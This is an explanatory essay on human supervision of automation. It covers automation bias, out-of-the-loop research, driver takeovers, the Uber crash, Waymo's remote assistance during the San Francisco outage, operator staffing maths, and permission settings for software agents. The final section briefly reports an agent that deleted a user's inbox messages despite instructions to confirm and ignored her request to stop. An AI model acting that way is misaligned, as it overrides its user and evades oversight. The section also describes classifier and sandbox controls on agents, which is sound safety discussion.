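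Requiring a person's approval suits actions that nobody can undo, such as unlocking a drawer of opioids. It may also keep people more alert than giving the computer the whole job. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets for pilots. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they made the final decision to release the weapon than when the computer did everything. But a reviewer who approves nearly every proposal within a second or two has probably stopped reading them.

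A veto lets work continue when nobody answers, which is convenient for detours but dangerous for opioids. Suppose operators open 70% of a cart's messages before the countdown ends and catch 90% of the errors in those messages. They would stop 63% of all errors (0.7 × 0.9), compared with 90% if the cart waited for approval. The hospital should therefore track how many countdowns expire with the message unopened, because the cart proceeds even if nobody has read it.

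An operator who answers requests can do other work between them or serve several carts. If checks on random trips find errors for which the carts sent no request, the role is failing, no matter how good the operator's answers are.

Monitoring requires little of the machine, which doesn't have to detect its own errors. Developers therefore rely on it when testing new systems, whose errors they can't yet predict. Longer glances away from the task and slower reactions in unannounced drills are signs that the operator is no longer monitoring effectively.

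Someone who sets goals in the morning and reviews results in the evening has time to think, but can correct mistakes only after they happen. The role is failing if nurses keep finding errors before the reviewer does, or if the reviewer finds the same fault every week and nobody fixes it.

A designer can choose among these roles by asking whether people could undo a mistake and whether the machine could safely wait. If a nurse can return a misdelivered refill, reviewing deliveries afterwards may be enough. If nobody can undo the action but the machine can wait, it should request approval, or at least do so when its confidence is low. The choice is difficult when a mistake can't be undone and is only seconds away. A person may still watch for it, but the machine also needs its own way of dealing with the emergency.

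### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but designers make errors too. They also leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

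Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even a motivated person can't watch something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. An operator who has to check the computer's decisions may also be unable to tell whether they are right, because the company installed the computer to make them better or faster than a person can.

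Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without use. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal running. This problem can go unnoticed for years after a plant is automated, until the operators who learned to run the process by hand are replaced by people who never did. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators hardly ever have to act.

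In Endsley's account, an operator has "situation awareness" when they perceive the relevant facts, understand them and anticipate what will happen next. According to NASA slides on why people cope badly with automation failures, operators fail to notice a problem, or notice it without understanding it, and they lose skills they have left to the machine for too long.

One example on the slides is a China Airlines flight in which one engine lost power. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew for some time. When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and went into a steep descent that badly damaged it. The pilots had only seconds to understand what was wrong.

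### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other information, even when the other information is correct. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. For example, an operator may not notice a stalled cart because no alarm sounded. It also produces errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, such as a computer's recommendation to send a cart down a flooded corridor.

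In a simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1998), every airline pilot who received a false automated warning of an engine fire shut the engine down. Yet in interviews the pilots said they wouldn't shut down an engine because of such a warning alone, but would reduce it to idle. So asking operators is a poor way to predict how they will respond to bad advice.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting a machine's errors, so a designer can't assume that expert reviewers will catch nearly all of them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and the most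 experienced about 45%.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines automation bias in Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and US Army and Navy air defence. It argues that the bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and that organisations can reduce it through training, design and better processes.

Making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in one experiment. Training has reduced errors of commission more reliably than errors of omission. In experiments, pairs were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had missed. The simplest precaution for a reviewer is to record a judgement before seeing the machine's, but this gives up much of the time the machine was meant to save.

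### Experiments on operators who are out of the loop

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested what happens when people lose automation they have been using. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. Their control ranged from working unaided to letting the program make every decision. At the levels in between, the program gave advice, acted if the participant approved, or acted unless the participant vetoed it. Then the program failed and the participants had to decide for themselves.

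People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and awareness was lower under automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working out an answer to watching a program produce one. People who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness, which supports giving operators some of the choices. The results also suggest that better displays alone may not be enough, because participants had trouble understanding the situation, not only seeing it.

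In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The studies measured performance in different ways, so the team ranked the conditions within each study and calculated how consistently the results changed as automation increased. Their scale runs from −1, for a measure that fell at every step, to +1, for one that rose at every step.

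| Measure | Studies | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation helped with routine work and made it feel easier, but left people worse at the task when the automation broke down. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Results varied considerably between studies. Of the 12 workload studies, six found that automation reduced workload, four found no effect and two found an increase. One of those two, by Endsley and Kaber, also found that awareness rose with automation.

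Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six studies that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. But according to their table of individual results, only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. The conclusion still fits with Endsley and Kiris's findings, and with other research showing that people remember an answer better if they produced it themselves.

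Rank correlations also measure how consistently performance changed, not how much, so a designer can't weigh +0.51 against −0.34. To judge the tradeoff, the designer needs to know how often failures happen and what their consequences are. Suppose a more automatic dispatch system saves 10 seconds of staff time on each of the hospital's 1,200 daily trips, or 200 minutes a day. If it fails once a month and the out-of-practice staff take an extra hour to recover, it still saves far more staff time than it loses. But if a patient waits that extra hour for an urgent antibiotic, the time saved may not justify the delay.

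### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on professionals. Licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator carried out a test procedure on the plant's pressure relief system, both by hand and with three degrees of help from software that guided or performed the steps. During the procedure, a valve failed to close.

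The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled the valve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

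- The valve failed, but the software that was helping the crew did not. Good software might well help people deal with a broken valve.
- The measure of awareness asked which plant readings were important, not what those readings were at the time.
- The crews themselves reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.
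- The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether gains in normal running came with losses during failures.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion. They have since argued that process control has no properly validated measure of awareness, so critics could make the same complaint about any study in the field. Endsley agreed with Wickens and colleagues on every objection except the first. She accepts that many real automation failures begin in the equipment the automation depends on. She adds that every scenario included a faulty valve, so the crews would have been expecting one after the first scenario, and that no other task competed for their attention.

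The first objection seems the most important. A crew with a broken valve still gets help from working software, while a driver whose car stops steering itself has lost that help. The nuclear experiment is therefore some evidence that more automation doesn't harm experts when the plant fails, but little evidence about what happens when the automation fails. The small sample makes even the first conclusion uncertain.

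Results from other nuclear studies are mixed. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures improved performance and reduced workload but lowered operators' awareness. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that showed operators what the automation was doing. The displays helped when individual components were automated, but the benefit was not repeated in an experiment where automation carried out whole procedures. So a designer can't assume that a better display will keep an operator involved once a machine takes over a long sequence of decisions.

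Endsley also cites a collection of 26 aviation accidents and incidents related to automation, and attributes 58% of them to crews who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. This shows that the problem affects trained professionals outside the laboratory. But the collection leaves out flights on which crews coped, so it can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs.

*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that researchers established the lumberjack effect only in trained operators doing well-defined tasks, so nobody knows whether it holds for the nearly one billion people who use generative AI. The point about well-defined tasks is fair, but the claim that the operators were trained is harder to accept, since most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had practised the task only briefly.

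### How long drivers need to take over

Whether the driver of an SAE level 3 car can take over on request depends on how much warning the car gives. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning included sound or vibration, or when they had already practised a takeover.

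These figures are group averages, and individual drivers vary more. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over in a simulator when nothing urgent was happening. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds. The drivers probably chose to take some of that time, since they had no reason to hurry.

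Level 3 cars give a fairly generous warning. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, a car that signals the driver to take over must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. That is more than three times the average takeover time, but less than the slowest drivers took. The regulation allows for those drivers by requiring the car to stop if nobody responds. The car must also brake or swerve if a collision is imminent, so the driver never has to prevent a crash that is two seconds away.

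Drivers can have both hands on the wheel before they are driving well. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they took over. So the 10 seconds are enough for most people to take hold of the car, but perhaps not to work out what the traffic around them is doing.

Few people have been able to buy a level 3 car. Honda leased about 100 in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, and BMW followed in Germany in 2024. China approved two level 3 models in December 2025, but only for selected operators on designated roads. In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz said it was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class for the time being, after low demand and high development costs. Level 3 is therefore still a small and uncertain business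 in 2026, and most drivers who buy automation get a level 2 system they must supervise throughout.

The reason may be partly commercial. Level 3 requires expensive sensors and backup systems and makes the manufacturer responsible for more of the driving, yet the early versions worked only on certain motorways and often only in slow traffic. A level 2 system is cheaper and works in more places because it relies on the driver to catch its mistakes, though drivers may not be able to do that.

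### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known case of a self-driving test car killing a pedestrian. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

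| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It changed the classification several times, between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision, but the software suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

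The software couldn't classify Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the system raised many false alarms, and braking hard for each one would also have been dangerous. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and Uber relied on the operator to act if it was. But the car did not alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

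Hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact would not have stopped the car in time. At 43 miles an hour, braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 26 metres to stop and had about 22. But if the brakes had acted immediately, the car would have hit her at less than 20 miles an hour. Volvo's emergency braking might have done better, but Uber disabled it whenever the car drove itself. In Volvo's simulations for the investigation, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

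Vasquez had looked down repeatedly during the trip towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. The safety board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little about their complacency.

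Uber relied on the operator for emergency braking, which gave Vasquez a role that people perform badly. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for most drivers, who take more than twice as long on average to respond. The design could therefore work only if the operator watched the road constantly for hours, even though she seldom had to intervene. Uber made this harder by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one in the autumn before the crash, and managers rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing the operators.

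None of this excuses watching television at the wheel, which Uber's rules forbade. But lapses of attention are predictable in this job, and Uber could have designed for them. After the crash, it put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time, removed the one-second delay and let Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own system. These changes gave operators a better chance of staying alert and made safety depend less on their alertness.

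In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, Arizona charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Millions of drivers of level 2 cars now have a job much like Vasquez's. Unlike her, they have had no training as test operators, and nobody reviews recordings of how they behave.

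In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. In 211 of the crashes it studied, a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. The agency could judge when the hazard became visible in 109 crashes, and in 59 of those the driver had at least five seconds to see it. Vasquez would have had about five seconds too. The agency concluded that Autopilot's controls on driver attention were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. These figures cover only crashes, so they don't show how often drivers stepped in successfully.

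Studies of ordinary driving have the advantage of including trips on which nothing went wrong. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation on, and others did not. Some found that it gave drivers an unsuitable workload, while others found a workload similar to that of manual driving.

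One reason for the disagreement may be that drivers' behaviour changes over time, which an hour-long experiment would miss. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car gave 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, and each warning escalated if the driver ignored it. Escalations became less frequent after the first week, but the drivers didn't become more attentive overall. They had learned how quickly they needed to respond to prevent an escalation, and then went back to what they were doing.

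In 2024, the same institute rated the safeguards on 14 partially automated systems, including how well each monitored the driver and responded to inattention. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Its analysis of crash records from Nissan and BMW cars found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, although simpler features such as automatic emergency braking do prevent them. The system's help with steering and the driver's loss of attention may have roughly cancelled out, but the data can't confirm this.

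Newer systems do more of the driving, which may make the supervisor's job harder. In October 2025, the highway safety agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after reports that cars had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. Some drivers said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. Two months later, Elon Musk said the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them. A driver who is texting can't supervise the car, and a better system gives drivers more reason to think they don't need to.

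### Testing the role before relying on it

An employer can check whether operators are doing their job before an accident happens. At airports, software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. This measures how well screeners detect weapons, which they rarely see in real bags, and gives them more practice at finding them.

The invented hospital could do the same with its approvals. Suppose an operator reviews 120 proposals a day and one in 10,000 is wrong. The operator will see a real error about once every 83 days, so the hospital would need years to learn whether the operator catches 90% of errors or 20%. If the hospital adds two false proposals a day, and blocks them before they reach a cart, it will have 100 results in 50 working days, which is enough to tell those two rates apart.

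To test takeovers, the hospital would need to run unannounced drills and should look at the slowest responses instead of the average. If a cart can wait safely for 10 seconds and one response in twenty takes longer than that, one failure in twenty won't be answered in time, even if operators take 4 seconds on average. The hospital should also drill operators late in a shift and after months in the job, since they are likely to be most attentive on their first morning.

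If operators fail these tests, the hospital could train them more or replace them, but if Bainbridge is right, their replacements would soon have the same trouble. Changing the role is usually more promising. The hospital could slow the carts so that operators have longer to respond, have a cart stop when nobody answers, or give operators some of the routine decisions so that they know what is going on when something fails.

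## Working out how many machines one operator can assist

An operator who only answers requests can serve several machines, and a hospital buying carts will want to know how many before it hires anyone. The simplest estimate compares the time a machine runs without help to the time the help takes. It leaves out the time machines spend waiting for an operator, which is short on most days but can be very long when many machines need help at once for the same reason.

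### Fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on the robot, including thinking time.

Suppose that in their first weeks the invented hospital's 40 carts each run for an average of 28.5 minutes before they need help, and that an operator takes 1.5 minutes to give it. Each cart then needs 1.5 minutes of attention in every 30, or 5% of an operator's time, so one operator has time for 20 carts. Olsen and Goodrich call this number the fan-out:

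fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (28.5 + 1.5) / 1.5 = 20.

By this measure, the hospital needs two operators.

A system with a higher fan-out isn't always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. If the hospital halved the carts' speed and their neglect time doubled to 57 minutes, the fan-out would rise to 39, but those 39 carts would deliver only as much as 20 carts at full speed.

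Interaction time is also harder to measure than it looks, because it includes choosing which cart to help, working out what is happening around it, deciding what it should do, and turning that decision into a command. A stopwatch started when the operator touches the controls misses much of this. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving the operator more robots than one person can handle, counting how many are working effectively at any time, and calculating interaction time from that count. If an operator with 40 carts kept an average of 16 working, the interaction time would be 28.5 / (16 − 1) = 1.9 minutes, even if the stopwatch showed 1.5. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, also use measured fan-out to estimate the effort of interaction.

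Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction time to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has more to choose from and more to remember. A hospital that measures 1.5 minutes in a trial with five carts should therefore measure it again with 20.

### Adding the wait

Fan-out assumes that each cart needs help just as the operator finishes with another. Real requests bunch together, so sometimes carts wait and at other times operators are idle. The 40 carts make 40 / 30 = 4/3 requests a minute, and each request takes 1.5 minutes, so they create two minutes of work every minute. Two operators would have no spare time to clear the backlog.

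Telephone engineers solved this problem early in the twentieth century, when they needed to know how many operators an exchange required. Their formula, Erlang C, gives the chance that a request has to wait. Let a be the workload, here 2, m the number of operators and t the interaction time. Then

- B = (aᵐ / m!) × m / (m − a)
- S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!
- chance of waiting = B / (S + B)
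- average wait = chance of waiting × t / (m − a).

With three operators, B = (8/6) × 3 = 4 and S = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The chance of waiting is 4/9, and the average wait is 4/9 × 1.5 = 0.67 minutes, or 40 seconds. With four operators, the chance falls to 4/23 and the average wait to about 8 seconds. With two operators, m − a is zero and the queue in this model grows without limit.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random from a very large population, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that any operator can answer any request and that interaction times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. Assuming a very large population overestimates the wait for a fleet of 40, because a cart that is already waiting can't make another request, so fewer new requests arrive as the queue grows. A version of the formula for a closed fleet accounts for this.

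| Operators | Average wait, Erlang C | Average wait, fleet of 40 | Carts waiting on average, fleet of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No limit | 3.2 minutes | 3.9 |
| 3 | 40 seconds | 29 seconds | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.1 |

So two operators could cope, but about four carts would be idle at any moment. A third operator would put roughly three of those carts back to work, while a fourth would add only half a cart on average. Unless some requests are urgent, the hospital should probably stop at three.

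Waits grow quickly as operators approach full occupation. If each answer took 15 seconds longer and requests kept arriving at the same rate, the average wait with three operators would rise from 40 seconds to 96, according to Erlang C. A slightly confusing screen can therefore lengthen the hospital's average wait by much more than the extra time operators spend looking at it.

### When every cart asks at once

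Both versions of the calculation assume that carts run into trouble independently, which is false during a fire alarm. Suppose the alarm closes the fire doors, all 40 carts stop, and each needs 1.5 minutes of an operator's time before it can move. Three operators, each helping one cart at a time, need 14 rounds, or 21 minutes, to clear them all. The average cart waits about nine minutes for help to begin, compared with less than a minute on an ordinary day.

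Hiring more operators helps little. A fourth operator cuts the 21 minutes to 15, and clearing every cart within three minutes would take 20 operators, nearly all of whom would be idle for the rest of the year. Sharing operators with hospitals in other cities would be cheaper, since those hospitals are unlikely to have a fire alarm at the same time.

Operators can shorten the wait for urgent requests by always taking them first. If a tenth of requests are urgent, this cuts their average wait on an ordinary day with three operators from 40 seconds to 14, while the others wait an average of 43 seconds. During the alarm, operators could finish with four urgent carts within three minutes, though the last cart would still take 21 minutes. The scheme depends on the cart or the software recognising which requests are urgent.

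A safe default makes the wait less harmful, but not shorter. If every cart pulls in to the wall, clear of doors and beds, before it calls for help, a 20-minute delay may only make refills late. If a cart stops in a doorway, the same delay could trap a patient.

Reducing the number of requests also helps on ordinary days. If the carts sent half as many, two operators could answer in an average of 30 seconds, which is faster than three operators did before. The hospital could achieve this by improving the carts or by raising the threshold for sending a request, though a higher threshold means accepting more mistakes by the carts. The alarm has a much better solution because all 40 requests have the same answer. If the alarm system sent the carts a list of closed doors, or if one operator could send a single instruction to the whole fleet, the job could take a minute or two.

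### Remote advice and remote driving

Driverless taxis and trucks already rely on operators of this kind. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can give a truck information or advice but can't drive it. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

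A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates a vehicle from a distance. This occupies the driver for as long as the vehicle moves, so the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out close to one. Remote driving also needs a fast connection. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 miles an hour travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would seriously hamper someone trying to brake for a pedestrian, but it hardly matters to someone confirming that a road is closed.

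Most of the companies told the senator that they offer only advice. Tesla said its staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

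According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but this ratio isn't a fan-out, because some vehicles are parked at any moment and the agents may have time to spare. The number of trips gives a better idea of the workload. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars made more than 400,000 trips a week. Even if the agents were never idle, they could have spent at most about 106 seconds on each trip on average.

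The agents respond to requests rather than watching particular cars. When a car sends a request, the software passes it to an available agent with the right training, who answers it and returns to the pool. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. Waymo told the senator in its letter that an answer takes seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. But Waymo declined to publish how often its cars send requests, or its ratio of operators to vehicles, saying that competitors could use the figures. Without the rate of requests, nobody outside the company can repeat the invented hospital's cart calculation for Waymo's taxis.

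### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog in answering them.

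The company gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the city's services.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some signals were dark, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it |
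| About 5:00 pm | Requests rose well above their usual volume, and agents took longer to answer |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first called Waymo's hotline about a car blocking an ambulance |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its taxi service, and city staff called again about the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city received its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, they couldn't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of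 more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is hard to reconcile with 829 cars and is probably a count of stops.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, which dispatchers were using to report cars that blocked streets and ambulances.

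The outage resembled the hospital's fire alarm but was worse in one respect, because a car waiting at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other driverless taxis. A waiting hospital cart makes no new requests, which limits the hospital's queue. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could depend on freeing another first. An agent who deals with each car separately may not notice this.

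Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account largely supports him. The cars behaved as designed, and the company took nearly an hour after the surge began to suspend the service. But the design also required a car awaiting confirmation to stay where it was until somebody answered. That default is reasonable when answers take seconds, but not when a car has to wait many minutes at a busy junction.

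Lost connections may have made things worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo's two accounts don't mention lost connections as a cause, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

Waymo's remedies mostly aim to reduce requests. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there context it would otherwise have to request. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals spike. The company has given its hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by priority. It would not tell the city when it would have more capacity to respond.

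Marking a blackout should work well in the next power cut, because one decision can replace hundreds of identical ones. It will help less when cars need help with a different problem, such as rubble in the road after an earthquake, so the company still needs a way to clear its cars off the streets when agents can't keep up. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available taxis if necessary. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. That seems sensible, since an outage that stops twice as many cars creates twice as many requests at once, however rarely each car needs help on an ordinary day.

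### Why a driverless car can still be human-assisted

A "driverless" car has no human driver, but people may still help it. Waymo calls its cars fully autonomous because the software makes every real-time driving decision and can reject a human agent's advice.

Sifakis's definitions are stricter, since a function counts as human-assisted even if a person only completes it. An agent who confirms that a signal is dark completes the car's perception, and one who suggests a path round a parked lorry assists with its planning, even though the car does all the steering. All the functions may therefore be machine-empowered for most of a trip, with one becoming human-assisted for a few seconds.

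Senator Markey's office argues in *the Remote Back Seat Operators (RAOs) report* that remote assistance raises questions about how autonomous these vehicles are. We can't judge this from the number of agents, because a car might request advice it doesn't need. Waymo says its cars sometimes send a request even when they could confidently proceed. In the power cut, however, some cars stood at junctions and couldn't move until an agent replied, though they were free to reject the advice.

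## Choosing how much software agents may do without approval

Like a driverless taxi, a software agent can stop and ask for help, but it may take hundreds of actions in one session, so its user has to decide in advance which ones should wait for approval. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and change programs. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's public service for developers.

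### What an agent does between instructions

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are programs that can read a file, run a command or send a message. The model receives the user's instruction and proposes a tool call. Other software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next call. This repeats until the model finishes, outputs a question for the user, or is interrupted by the user.

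Suppose the invented hospital's programmers use a coding agent on the software that dispatches the carts, and one programmer asks it to fix a bug that sends carts to the old locations of wards that have moved. The agent might find the file of ward locations, edit the code, run the tests, read an error message, install a missing package and edit the code again. It might then propose restarting the live dispatch system. The programmer specified none of these steps, and a mistake in the restart could stop all 40 carts.

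A permission check can run after the model proposes an action and before software carries it out. Telling the agent in its instructions to ask for approval isn't enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

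*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers have to check an agent's actions as well as the code it writes, because an action may leave no trace in the code. If the hospital's agent copied patient records to an outside server during a test, the finished program could still be perfect. Conversely, approving every command reveals little about the program's quality. The paper cites research in which developers found it hard to review unfamiliar code written by agents and sometimes relied on passing tests instead. Permission settings cover only the agent's actions, so the hospital's programmers would still have to review the code.

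### Four permission settings

Under the most cautious setting, a person approves each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally worked this way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked before changing any file or running any command, so users could not leave it to do a large task unattended.

Under another setting, the agent follows rules the user writes in advance, which allow some kinds of action, forbid others and require approval for the rest. However, a command's name may not reveal what it can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

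A third setting replaces the person with an automatic check. In Claude Code's "auto mode", released as a preview in March 2026, a classifier examines each action before it runs. It blocks actions it rates as risky and allows the rest. After a block, the agent tries another approach. If the blocks continue, Claude Code prompts the user.

Finally, the agent can act freely inside an isolated environment, often called a sandbox. This may be a separate computer, or a closed-off part of one, that holds copies of files and has little or no connection to anything else. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a sandbox protects the user only if somebody configures it correctly. For example, the agent isn't really isolated if the hospital's test computer stores a password for the live dispatch system.

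The choice depends on whether the user can reverse the agent's actions, what the agent can reach, and how much an error would cost.

| Setting | Reversibility | Access | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Suits actions that nobody can undo | Can include live systems, if the person understands each request | High enough to justify the person's time |
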